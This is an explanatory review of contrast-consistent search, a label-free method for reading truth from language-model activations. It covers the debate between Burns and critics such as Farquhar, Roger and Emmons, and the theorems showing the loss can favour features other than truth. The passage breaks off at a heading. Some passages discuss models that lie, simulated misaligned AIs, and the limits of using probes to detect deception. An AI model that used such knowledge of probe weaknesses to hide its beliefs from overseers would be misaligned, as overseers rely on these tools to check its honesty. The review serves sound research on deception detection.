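# Replies to the critiques of contrast-consistent search, and how later research on truth directions bore them out

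## How contrast-consistent search works and what its critics said

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is a method for sorting statements into true and false by reading a language model's internal state as it processes them. It needs no examples that people have marked true or false, and it ignores the model's written replies. Burns, Ye and colleagues introduced it in December 2022 in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Criticism began the same month and continued through 2023. The method's developers and sympathisers replied, in some cases making claims about language models that later experiments could check.

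### Why researchers wanted a method without labels

Language models sometimes output falsehoods, which Burns and colleagues attribute partly to their training. A model that learns to imitate human text also learns common misconceptions. A model that learns from human ratings gets rewarded for text that raters believe, including errors they miss. Making the model bigger probably won't help, because the problem is the training objective, not the model's ability.

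One remedy is to train a detector on questions with known answers. This works only while people know the answers. Where they answer badly, the detector may learn what people would say rather than what is true. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that, on a task at which pretrained models far outperform people, five annotators produced perfectly consistent labels that were right only 60% of the time on the test set. Prompting a model with such labels failed to bring out its full ability.

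Labels also have a conceptual limit, because they record what people think is true, which may differ from what a model knows. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), who are among the method's sharpest critics, acknowledge in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows. Burns and colleagues had in mind cases such as an AI system trained to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players profit from lying. The system's messages would be unreliable, but its internal state might still represent which of them were false.

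*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to tasks that people can't supervise. One is to train on easy questions that people can answer and hope that the result carries over to hard ones. The other is to use methods that need no labels, and CCS is one of these.

### Activations, probes and directions

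A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The list has 1,024 numbers in UnifiedQA and 4,096 in GPT-J, two of the models in the CCS paper. A list of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, which is why researchers speak of "directions" in activation space.

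A linear probe predicts a property from such a point by multiplying each of the point's numbers by a weight, adding up the results and comparing the total with a threshold. The weights define a direction, and the total measures how far along that direction the point lies. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Alain and Bengio first used linear probes on image-recognition networks. Companies now run probes on live products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the probes that Google uses to catch requests for help with cyberattacks.

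Most probes are trained on labelled examples. A researcher labels each example true or false, and an optimiser adjusts the probe's weights so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The usual method is logistic regression, which converts the probe's weighted sum into a probability.

The mean-difference direction, which is simpler still, is the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones. To classify a new statement, one checks which side of the midpoint between the two averages it falls on. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) describes both this method and logistic regression. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate the groups better when the line between their centres separates them poorly, because it uses every example and the mean difference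 depends only on the centres.

Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first direction, called the top component, will separate true statements from false ones if they lie far apart compared with everything else that varies in the data. If something else varies more, the top component will mostly follow that instead. A feature that accounts for much of the variation is called salient, and much of the argument over CCS concerns whether truth is salient.

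### The method on one question

Contrast-consistent search starts with a question written out twice, once with each answer. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", which together form a contrast pair. The model reads each text separately, and the researcher records the activations at the last token. The paper's main experiments use activations from the last layer. The method uses no labels for which text is correct, only the fact that one is true and the other false.

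The two texts also differ in their last word, which could ruin the search. A probe that gave probability 1 to every text ending in "Yes" and 0 to every text ending in "No" would look perfectly consistent and confident, but it would answer "yes" to every question. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the two groups separately. They subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts in the dataset from the activation of each "Yes" text, then do the same for the "No" texts, so that both groups are centred on zero. They also rescale the activations, but describe this as less essential.

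Next, a linear probe turns each normalised activation into a probability that the text is true:

p = σ(θ · activation + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is an offset, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result is p⁺ for the "Yes" text and p⁻ for the "No" text.

Suppose, for example, that along the direction θ the "Yes" text about cats scores 5.2, while "Yes" texts average 3.0. The "No" text scores −2.4, while "No" texts average −1.0. Subtracting the averages leaves 2.2 and −1.4. With b at zero, the sigmoid then gives p⁺ = 0.90 and p⁻ = 0.20.

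The loss function measures how badly the probe is doing on the pair:

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is the consistency loss. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one. Here they add up to 1.10, so the term is 0.1² = 0.01. A probe that output 0.5 for everything would make this term zero, so the loss has a second term, the confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to zero. Here it is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.05. An optimiser adjusts θ and b to lower the average loss over all the pairs in the dataset. Burns and colleagues ran it ten times from random starting points and kept the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels.

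To answer the question, the method averages its two estimates of the probability of "yes", which are p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. For the cats this gives (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "yes".

Other values of p⁺ and p⁻ show which outputs the loss favours:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | Averaged probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
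| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | 0.5 |

The row for 0.4 shows the best constant guess under this loss. Roger (2023) worked out in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that this guess is 0.4 rather than 0.5 because the confidence term rewards probabilities near zero but not those near one. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this by including 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ among the quantities in the minimum.

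The confidence term contributes more to the probe's accuracy than the consistency term does. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one term removed, using five datasets on which full CCS scored between 87% and 100%. With only the confidence term, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100%. With only the consistency term, it fell to between 60% and 70%. Blocking the trivial solutions that the confidence term was supposed to prevent helped the consistency-only probes little, with accuracy ranging from 58% to 77% depending on the dataset and the blocking method. They argue that extreme probabilities require activations far out along θ, so the confidence term pulls the probe towards directions in which the data vary a lot. The loss therefore favours salient features as well as the logical property that motivated it.

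### Which group is the true one

The first two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers, because swapping p⁺ and p⁻ changes neither term of the loss. If a probe's probabilities add up to one on every pair, reversing the signs of θ and b swaps them on all the pairs at once. So if such a probe gets every question right, the reversed probe gets every question wrong with the same loss. Training therefore separates the statements into two groups without indicating which group is true.

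Burns and colleagues scored the predictions on the test set under both labellings and reported the higher accuracy. This choice uses one bit of information from the correct answers. It also means that no probe can score below 50%, and that even a worthless one will score above 50% on average. If a probe's answers were independent coin flips on 400 questions, the size of most of the paper's test sets, the choice would add about two percentage points. A probe with random weights can gain much more, because its answers are not independent of one another. Roger argued that random probes were a better baseline than 50%. The paper also compared CCS with the model's own answers, which it scored under only one labelling.

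The paper's appendix outlines a way to tell which group is true without using labels. If statements A and B fall into different groups, one is true and the other false, so "A and B" must be false and "A or B" must be true. The groups those compound statements fall into would then show which is which, provided the model handles "and" and "or" properly. The reported results do not use this procedure. Later studies have mostly continued to use labels for this step. Canavan and colleagues, for example, choose whichever sign scores better for their unsupervised probes. This matters little for a probe that separates the groups well, since a handful of questions with known answers would show which group is true, but it matters more when accuracy is close to chance.

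### What the paper reported

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, ranging from film reviews to common-sense reasoning, with about nine prompt phrasings per dataset. They mainly compared contrast-consistent search with zero-shot prompting, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer it considers more probable. They calibrated this baseline by shifting its threshold until half the answers came out each way, which suits datasets with equal numbers of each answer.

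CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, four points higher than calibrated zero-shot prompting at 67.2%. Logistic regression with labels, which the paper treats as a ceiling, reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between zero-shot prompting and that ceiling. These averages exclude the model T0, whose training had already covered nine of the ten datasets. CCS raised accuracy on T5 from 58.8% to 71.5% but lowered it on RoBERTa from 64.3% to 62.1%. Without T5, the average gain over the other four models was slightly less than two points.

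The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much from one phrasing to another as that of zero-shot prompting. CCS remained accurate when Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by placing a string of absurd answers before the question. UnifiedQA's zero-shot accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the absurd answers hardly affected most of the other models, and the paper notes that correct answers in the same position had a similar effect. UnifiedQA's accuracy may therefore have dropped because the format was unfamiliar, not because the answers were false.

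Burns and colleagues also trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on the others. On most datasets, it did nearly as well as a probe trained on that dataset. They took this as a sign that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS approximately finds it. They acknowledged that they had not tested the method on models that were actively lying.

### The two main objections

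The first criticism is that CCS finds whatever feature is most salient in the activations, which may or may not be truth. Huben suggested in December 2022 that a model able to play many roles could contain many truth-like features. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that CCS sometimes learned features unrelated to truth. Farquhar and colleagues made the fullest case in December 2023, using mathematical proofs and experiments that inserted distractions into the text.

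The other objection is that simpler methods do about as well. Emmons argued in May 2023 that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, since standard techniques such as PCA nearly match CCS when given the same pairs. Farquhar and colleagues ran their own comparison and largely agreed. If they are right, the accuracy figures are little evidence that CCS works by exploiting the logical consistency of truth, which was the CCS paper's main reason for expecting the method to find truth and not something else.

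## What defenders replied, and which replies could be tested

Collin Burns, the lead author of the CCS paper, discussed some of the critics' main points before most of them had written. In December 2022, the month the paper came out, Burns published a long post about it on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers. Burns gave reasons for expecting this kind of method to work on future models, but no new experiments. Much of the later argument concerns four hypotheses in the post.

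### What Burns expected, and what the paper left open

Burns was mostly interested in models that don't exist yet. In the post, Burns imagines "GPT-n", a future language model that knows far more than people do and could, for example, predict next year's news accurately. People couldn't check such a model's harder claims, so they couldn't label examples for a probe. A method without labels treats questions the same way whether or not people can answer them, so Burns argued that its success on questions people can answer is some evidence about how it would do on the others. Burns also assumed that GPT-n would not actively try to hide what it represents.

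Burns pointed out a gap in this argument. Current models learn from human text, and Burns guessed that the truth-like feature inside them corresponds roughly to "what a human would say is true". GPT-n might have another feature for what the model itself takes to be true. If so, finding the first feature in today's models doesn't show that the same search would find the second in GPT-n.

In the post, Burns also says the paper does not show that current models have beliefs in any meaningful sense, that anyone could tell a model's beliefs apart from what a human would say, or that CCS can recover knowledge people lack. Burns added that the method needed a lot of improvement. It sometimes did no better than chance, and it seemed less consistent on autoregressive models, which generate text one token at a time. Burns did claim that unlabelled activations are enough to sort answers into true and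 false with surprising accuracy, even in some cases where the model's own outputs are unreliable.

Burns and the later critics agreed that CCS, in its existing form, could easily find somebody else's opinion when applied to a very capable model. They disagreed about whether further work could fix this.

### The four hypotheses

Burns's plan for fixing it rests on these hypotheses:

1. GPT-n will consistently represent only a small number of truth-like features.
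2. Researchers can find and list all of them, using something like CCS.
3. One of them will be whether the text is actually true.
4. Researchers can work out which one it is without labels.

The argument for the first is that a model computes what helps it predict text. On a random question, it may help to track whether an answer is true and whether a person would think it is, but it would rarely help to track whether Bill Gates would think so unless the text had mentioned him.

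To list the features, Burns suggested running the search repeatedly, each time looking for a low-loss feature uncorrelated with those already found.

Burns gave a longer argument for the third hypothesis. Suppose a prompt lists questions that GPT-n can answer but people can't, each followed by its correct answer. A good predictor of text should continue the pattern and answer the next question correctly. To do that, it has to infer that the earlier answers were true, much as current models infer the sentiment of a review because it helps them predict the next sentence. Burns was less sure of this last step, since a model may represent many perspectives and characters, but thought that some fairly simple change to the prompt or the training would make the model represent truth if it didn't already.

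The fourth hypothesis is about how much information it takes to pick the right feature from the list. Picking one out of two takes one bit, and picking one out of eight takes three. Burns imagined needing one to three bits and thought that even ten, enough to pick one out of 1,024, would not be very different.

Burns sketched two ways of supplying those bits without labels. The first, for distinguishing "what a human would say" from "what GPT-n believes", is to test both candidates on questions too hard for any human. The human feature should then be near 50%, while the model's own belief should be confident. The second is for a model that also represents what a misaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with ours) would say. Burns suspected that this simulated AI could be made to keep track of when it was lying. If so, its representations should be better than the honest candidate's at predicting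 when the two disagree, which would show which was which.

A commenter called Ansh objected to the first of these methods because people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant facts. The human feature might therefore not stay near 50%. Burns replied that researchers could pick questions on which people have no real opinion. Ansh agreed that this might work, but worried that a deceptive model might not represent the truth at all.

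The plan works only if all four hypotheses are true. If there are thousands of truth-like features, listing them may not be practical. If truth isn't on the list, no method of choosing from the list will find it. Burns expected some of the details to be wrong and presented the plan as a sketch of what a full solution might look like.

### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano replied in the comments. He had co-written *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report on how to extract a model's knowledge when people can't check its answers. He mostly agreed with the post but thought Burns overstated the importance of not using labels.

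Christiano reasoned that an ordinary labelled probe could learn either to report the truth or to predict whatever answer the labeller would give. Both strategies fit the training data when the labels are right. Regularisation, which penalises complicated solutions during training, favours whichever strategy is simpler to read off the activations. If truth lies along a single direction and the alternatives need complicated calculations, a labelled probe and CCS should both find truth. If truth is hard to read off, neither method can be relied on to find it. Christiano therefore saw how simply a model represents truth as the core question, and whether to use labels as less important.

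He gave better than even odds that reporting the truth would be the simpler strategy, at least for some time after models pass human level, and he called testing this a key priority. But he didn't find Burns's argument about GPT-n very convincing, because it wasn't clear to him why a model that understood things people don't would represent the truth of English sentences about those things in a very simple way.

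Burns answered that future models would probably represent truth much as current ones represent sentiment. Burns put the chance that GPT-n will either do this or be easy to modify so that it does at about 75 to 80%, and guessed that Christiano's estimate might be 60%. Burns said that most of the 75 to 80% came from the second possibility, so Burns's confidence that an unmodified model would represent truth this way must have been lower.

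They also read the paper's results differently. Christiano wasn't surprised that CCS could match zero-shot prompting, since a model about to output an answer probably represents something close to that answer quite clearly. He thought CCS had to beat zero-shot prompting to provide evidence. He estimated that it closed about half the accuracy gap between zero-shot prompting and logistic regression with labels, though the averages in the paper come to about a quarter. Even the labelled result was hard to interpret, because labels may teach the probe what the task is asking for as well as where to find the truth.

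Burns replied that the surprising part was finding the feature without labels. Burns would have expected the model to represent the answer clearly, but would also have expected to need a labelled probe to find it. Burns agreed that the paper said little about whether future models would represent truth linearly on questions beyond human knowledge.

Burns said that CCS doesn't strictly need truth to be represented linearly, because a small neural network can replace the linear probe. In preliminary experiments, this had worked about as well, though less reliably. A linear probe's failure is therefore evidence against a linear representation of truth, but it doesn't rule out a simple nonlinear one.

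### Replies to the 2023 criticism

In May 2023, Emmons argued in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search* that simpler methods do about as well as CCS. Burns had little to deny, since Emmons took the figures from the CCS paper itself and quoted the statement in its introduction that one can often find truth by taking the top principal component. Burns also gave Emmons feedback on the post.

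In a comment under the December post, Burns explained that contrast-pair PCA came first, after a period in which nothing worked. It had some problems, and a good direction often appeared among the top two components, not just as the top one. Relying so heavily on variance also seemed odd, since later layers of a model can rescale any direction. This led to another clustering method that ignored scale. Burns then began to think of these methods as ways of finding a direction with consistent answers, and after more experiments that idea became CCS. This history explains why the methods resemble one another, but it doesn't show that the consistency condition contributes much to CCS's performance.

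Burns's most detailed reply to a critic is a comment on Roger's March 2023 post, *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*. Roger had found more than twenty orthogonal directions that classified statements almost as well as the first one CCS found. He took this to mean that a few bits would not be enough to pick out the model's beliefs.

Burns accepted most of the results but not this conclusion. Burns wrote that the CCS paper was "definitely" not claiming to have found a uniquely good direction. To Burns, what mattered was how many of the twenty were functionally different, meaning that they sorted the statements into different groups. If two groups of points lie far apart in a space with thousands of dimensions, a great many boundaries can separate them at very different angles and still give the same answers. Burns thought this was the most likely explanation of what Roger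 had found.

This is easy to test, but the result depends on the choice of statements. Two probes that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of statements, because they disagree only where one of them is wrong. A probe for truth and a probe for common opinion would therefore look almost equivalent on simple factual questions, where both would usually be right. A better test would use statements on which truth and common opinion differ, such as popular misconceptions.

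Another of Roger's results encouraged Burns. When Roger removed the mean-difference direction from the activations, both CCS and labelled probes fell to chance. To Burns this suggested that "there really is just functionally one truth-like feature/direction". CCS had not found that exact direction, but Burns thought it might with a little more work. He suggested using CCS to sort the statements into two groups, then discarding the probe and testing whether the difference between the groups' average activations was a better direction than the probe's.

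A small calculation shows why it might be. Let T be the average activation of the true statements and F the average of the false ones, with equally many of each. Suppose CCS puts 90% of each kind in the right group. If the misplaced statements are typical of their kind, the averages of the two groups are

0.9T + 0.1F and 0.1T + 0.9F

and the difference between them is 0.8(T − F). This is shorter than the mean difference computed from labels but points in exactly the same direction, so the errors would do no harm. In practice the misplaced statements probably won't be typical. They will tend to be the ones close to the probe's boundary, and that would tilt the result. One could measure the damage by removing the new direction from the activations and checking whether fresh probes still work.

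Burns made smaller points in the same comment. Roger had reported that probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. Burns agreed that future work should compare against them, but doubted that they would do so well on most models and datasets. Burns also considered the gap between 75% and 95% large, since closing it cuts the errors to a fifth. Trained probes often had a high loss on statements they hadn't seen in training, but Burns replied that accuracy mattered more than loss. Burns added that researchers could always include the hard questions they cared about in the training data, because the method needs no labels.

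### The critics' terms, and a review

In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues published a discussion post alongside their paper. They had wanted CCS to work and had spent a lot of time trying to build a deception detector with it. By the end, they were more than 95% confident that CCS was unlikely to be directly helpful in implementing alignment strategies. They were 70% confident that the same was true of the wider family of methods that look for consistency without labels. The figures come from a poll of five of the six authors.

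Both the post and the paper address Burns's plan. Farquhar and colleagues doubted that there would be only a few truth-like features, for a reason similar to the Bill Gates example. Knowing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and which superstitions are common, would help in predicting internet text. A model probably has room for all of this, since models can store many features in overlapping directions. More consistency conditions might rule out trivial distractions, such as random words in the prompt, but they might not rule out a simulated person's beliefs, which can be as consistent as the model's own.

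The discussion post goes further, and its argument bears on Burns's fourth hypothesis. It says that testing the candidates on questions too hard for people separates the model's beliefs from a human's, but not from those of another simulated superhuman being. A very capable model might simulate a near-copy of itself that is wrong about one thing, because imagining that one is wrong is a useful way to reason. However, Farquhar and colleagues said they had no solid empirical evidence against the idea that truth-like features are few. They also found it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from the knowledge of characters they simulate.

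Unusually for critics, they listed results that would substantially change their minds about this kind of method:

- a demonstration, from the workings of the model, that it encodes its own knowledge differently from simulated knowledge
- a loss function that needs no labels and whose logic gives a strong reason to expect it to find the model's own knowledge
- an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a search has found

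They said the last of these bore on one of their main disagreements with the CCS authors. In their view, nobody had shown that the model's own knowledge was among the features CCS had found. CCS might instead have found the knowledge of a simulated character who usually agrees with the human labellers. Higher accuracy on ordinary datasets wouldn't settle this, and their list doesn't include it.

The critics had predicted that CCS would pick up the beliefs of simulated people in a dataset of statements that implied a political stance and the mistaken beliefs that go with it. Instead, they got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suggested several possible reasons, including a bug and a model too weak to notice the pattern. They said their confidence in the hypothesis had fallen, but most of them were still 90 to 95% confident, and one was at 75%.

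The disagreement is partly about what standard a solution should meet. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* asked for one that would work in the worst case, whatever form the model's knowledge took. Farquhar and colleagues thought a full solution was somewhere between extremely difficult and "approximately impossible", but mostly agreed that partial ones were possible. Burns had set the worst case aside from the start, hoping to use helpful regularities that neural networks happen to have. In *Collin Burns on Alignment Research and Discovering Latent Knowledge*, an interview about the paper, he worried that much theoretical work on alignment was ungrounded and "too worst case". But the critics thought the problem of simulated beliefs would probably affect ordinary cases too.

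Burns and colleagues appear not to have published a direct answer to the December 2023 paper. Burns commented on drafts of it, according to its acknowledgements. Burns and colleagues posted a revised version of their own paper in March 2024. A year earlier, Burns had promised Roger one correction, a note that the first figure in their paper showed results on training data.

In January 2024, Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who had worked at METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the paper and Burns's post in a comment on the post. Chan had expected the method to fail and gave Burns credit for trying it when others were sceptical. He was sympathetic to the line of research but conceded most of the criticism of CCS itself. He wrote that CCS doesn't reliably find a robust truth direction, and he was fairly confident that the contrast pairs account for its performance. He no longer considered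 the basic version particularly promising. Chan had spent about eight hours on the review, was not a specialist in probes, and hadn't fully worked through the critics' proofs.

Chan defended a more modest claim, that *some* truth-like feature is salient on many simple datasets and that linear probes can find it. He guessed that language models contain no actual truth vector, but thought that simple methods might still work in the average case. He also thought that only experiments could settle how closely directions inside models correspond to truth.

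### Which replies took a risk

Burns's first hypothesis was an advance prediction, because in 2022 nobody had yet searched a model repeatedly for further truth-like features. The idea that Roger's twenty probes are functionally equivalent came after Roger's results and was designed to fit them. That fit is weak evidence, because one can usually find some explanation for a known result. The idea may still be right, and it implies that the probes give nearly the same answers to the same questions. Roger hadn't reported whether they do, so checking this would test the idea.

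The table sorts the main replies by this standard. "Before" means before the critiques of 2023.

| Claim | Who and when | Before or after | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model consistently represents only a few truth-like features | Burns, 2022 | Before | Many features that satisfy the consistency conditions but sort statements differently |
| A search like CCS can list all of them | Burns, 2022 | Before | A truth-like feature that labelled probes find and repeated searches miss |
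| One of them is actual truth, even where people don't know the answer | Burns, 2022 | Before | A model that can answer such questions correctly but has no feature that tracks the right answers |
| Researchers can pick out that feature without labels | Burns, 2022 | Before | A label-free rule that picks the wrong feature in cases where the answer is known; this counts only against that rule |
| Future models will represent truth simply, or will after an easy modification (75–80%) | Burns, under the 2022 post | Before | Capable models in which simple probes keep failing, whatever the prompt or training |
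| Reporting the truth is simpler than predicting what the labeller would say (better than even odds) | Christiano, under the 2022 post | Before | Regularised probes that follow the labeller's mistakes on questions where the model knows better |
| Roger's many accurate probes are functionally equivalent | Burns, 2023 | After | Frequent disagreement among them, especially where truth and opinion differ |
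| There is functionally one truth-like feature | Burns, 2023 | After | Two features with low loss that give different answers on the same statements |
| The groups CCS finds may yield a better direction than its probe does | Burns, 2023, as a question | After | Fresh probes that still work once the new direction is gone |
| Some truth-like feature is salient on many simple datasets | Chan, 2024 | After | Failure of contrast-pair PCA on most such datasets |
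| The paper never claimed a uniquely good direction | Burns, 2023 | After | A passage in the paper that makes the claim; no experiment on a model could |
| CCS is only a prototype, with plenty of easy improvements left | Burns, 2022 | Before | Nothing definite, since any failure can be a reason for more work |

The last claim is reasonable for a new method, but it sets no deadline for the improvements and no level of accuracy they should reach, so a defender could still use it to answer any bad result long after 2022. The point about a uniquely good direction corrects a reading of the paper, and it can be right without making CCS any more likely to find truth.

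Burns's four hypotheses are hard to test on current models because they are about GPT-n. If an experiment on a 2022 model finds dozens of functionally different truth-like features, a defender can reply that a more capable model will have fewer. A critic can dismiss a success by arguing that in a weaker model, human opinion and the model's own belief are the same. Results from current models therefore bear on these hypotheses only as far as the models resemble GPT-n. They are more relevant to the claims from 2023, which are about models that Roger had already tested.

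The table leaves out the strongest claim in this area, that models have a universal truth direction which works across topics, sentence forms and tasks. Burns and colleagues had suggested something close to this, but the researchers who argued for a universal direction mostly came later and used labelled probes. The four hypotheses require only that a model represent truth in some form that a search can find, so evidence against a universal direction does not count against Burns and colleagues on those hypotheses.

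## Mathematical arguments about what the loss function can find

Part of the dispute can be studied without a language model, because the loss is a short formula from which one can work out which probes it favours. The CCS paper argued for this formula on the grounds that few features besides truth would be consistent across a statement and its negation. Farquhar and colleagues responded with two theorems showing that a probe can divide the questions into any two groups and achieve the same loss.

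### The two theorems

Take any yes-no property of the questions, and let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't. The property could be whether "yes" is the correct answer, whether the question has an even number of letters, or the result of a coin flip made for each question. Now define a probe by

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q)

The first theorem states that this probe has zero loss. Its two probabilities add up to one, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is (h + 1 − (1 − h))/2 = h, which means that the probe answers "yes" exactly when the question has the property. For n questions there are 2ⁿ such properties, all with the same perfect loss. (A sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, so a real probe can only get close.)

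The second theorem covers imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives the answers f(q), and let g(q) be any other set of answers. Where f and g agree, leave the probabilities alone. Where they disagree, replace p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻. The new probe gives the answers g and has exactly the same loss as the old one. In symbols, the new probe is

p′ = p ⊕ (f ⊕ g), where a ⊕ b = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

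When a and b are each 0 or 1, this operation is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1.

For the question about cats, with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the replacement gives 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, so it is still 0.1 away from 1. The confidence loss stays the same only in the corrected version, because the shortest distance to 0 or 1 is 0.1 before and after the replacement. Under the original loss, the total would fall from 0.05 to 0.02.

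Researchers already knew that reversing a probe's answers to every question doesn't change its loss. The second theorem extends this to any subset of the questions, so comparing the losses of two probes can't show which one tracks truth.

### A probe that follows the last word

Farquhar and colleagues illustrated the first theorem with film reviews. Each contrast pair consists of a review followed by the label "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added a random last word, "Shed" to both texts in half of the pairs and "Banana" to both texts in the rest. If h is 1 for "Shed", the theorem gives the probabilities in the last column:

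| End of the text | Probe that detects "Shed" | Probe from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Shed | 1 | 0 |
| positive. Banana | 0 | 0 |
| negative. Banana | 0 | 1 |

The theorem's probe has zero loss on both pairs. Its averaged prediction is 1 for "Shed" and 0 for "Banana", so it classifies every "Shed" review as positive and every "Banana" review as negative, whatever the reviewer wrote.

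A probe that only detected "Shed" would have the maximum consistency loss of 1 on every pair, because both texts in a pair end in the same word and would get the same probability. The theorem's probe instead outputs 1 if the label is "positive" or the last word is "Banana", but not both.

### Whether normalisation prevents this

In the comments under the critics' discussion post, Sam Marks, who had studied how models represent true and false statements, doubted that CCS could learn such a probe. No weighted sum of "which label" and "which last word" separates the first and fourth rows of the table from the middle two. Normalisation should also remove any label information that a linear probe could use.

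Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, replied that normalisation removes the label but not its exclusive-or with the last word, if the model stores that combination along its own direction. For example, a model could have only three activations: the first is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative", the second is 1 for "Shed" and −1 for "Banana", and the third is the product of the first two.

| End of the text | Activations | After normalisation |
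|---|---|---|
| positive. Shed | (1, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) |
| negative. Shed | (−1, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| positive. Banana | (1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| negative. Banana | (−1, −1, 1) | (0, −1, 1) |

The "positive" texts average (1, 0, 0) and the "negative" texts average (−1, 0, 0), so subtracting the averages removes only the first number. A linear probe on the third number, with a large enough weight, gives almost exactly the theorem's probabilities. Without the third number, Marks would have been right, because the two texts in each pair would be identical after normalisation. Then p⁺ would equal p⁻, and the loss couldn't fall below 0.2, which a constant guess achieves.

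Shah added that it wasn't clear how more normalisation could help, because the correct answer is a combination of the same kind. A text is true if its label matches the sentiment of the review, so removing every combination that involves the label would also remove truth.

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya et al., 2024) works through similar algebra and proposes a way round the problem. The method averages the two texts in each pair, clusters these averages, and normalises each cluster separately. In the example, averaging cancels the first and third numbers but keeps the second, so the clusters would be the "Shed" pairs and the "Banana" pairs. Within the "Shed" cluster, the third number is 1 for every "positive" text, so subtracting the average removes it. The information about truth remains because each cluster contains both good and bad reviews.

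However, the average of a pair can also retain the sentiment of the review, which both texts share. If the clusters followed sentiment, every "positive" text would be true in one cluster and false in the other, so the same subtraction would remove the information about truth. The repair therefore depends on the clusters following the distraction rather than sentiment.

### Whether models store such combinations

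Shah suggested that a model might store the third number because a weighted sum of all three, followed by a threshold, can compute any yes-no function of the two properties. This could be useful in later layers.

Marks thought this very unlikely to be true in general, because labelled probes often work on data that differ from their training data. If every training text ends in "Shed", the first and third numbers are identical, and a probe will give them equal weight. On texts ending in "Banana", the two numbers have opposite signs and cancel, so the probe should do no better than chance.

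Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, set out to prove Shah wrong. Marks gave Llama-2-13B statements about the locations of cities, half of them containing "not". Half began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:". Whether a text contains exactly one of "Alice" and "not" is of no obvious use to a model, yet a linear probe could detect this almost perfectly. It still could after Marks centred the statements with and without "not" separately, the same operation as normalisation in CCS. Marks got similar results for every combination tried, including one of "true" or "false" with "banana" or "shed", and conceded that Shah was right.

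Marks also shuffled the model's weights and repeated the test. The probe did no better than 75%, the accuracy it would get by detecting whether *either* word was present, since "or" and "exclusive or" agree in three cases out of four. The combinations therefore seem to come from what the model has learned, and not just from the large number of activations.

The finding may not hold everywhere. In the comments under *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, one researcher reported testing a different model on "Alice" and the sentiment of Amazon reviews. Probes scored over 90% on each property but at most 75% on the combination. The researcher called this a low-confidence result.

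Another commenter suggested that these combinations are a side effect. The way a model represents one property may shift slightly when another is present, and a probe can pick up the shift. The combinations would then be faint, as they were in Marks's data, where "not" and "Alice" lay along the first and third principal components and their exclusive-or only started to show from about the sixth.

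Faint combinations would also explain why labelled probes transfer at all. If the third number is only 0.3 times as large as the first, the mean-difference direction gives it 0.3 times the weight. A "positive" text then scores 1 + 0.09 with "Shed" and 1 − 0.09 with "Banana", so the probe still works. Contrast-consistent search is more vulnerable to faint combinations because its normalisation is designed to remove the first number. A combination too faint to change a labelled probe's classifications could then be among the strongest differences left within the pairs.

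### What a linear probe can express

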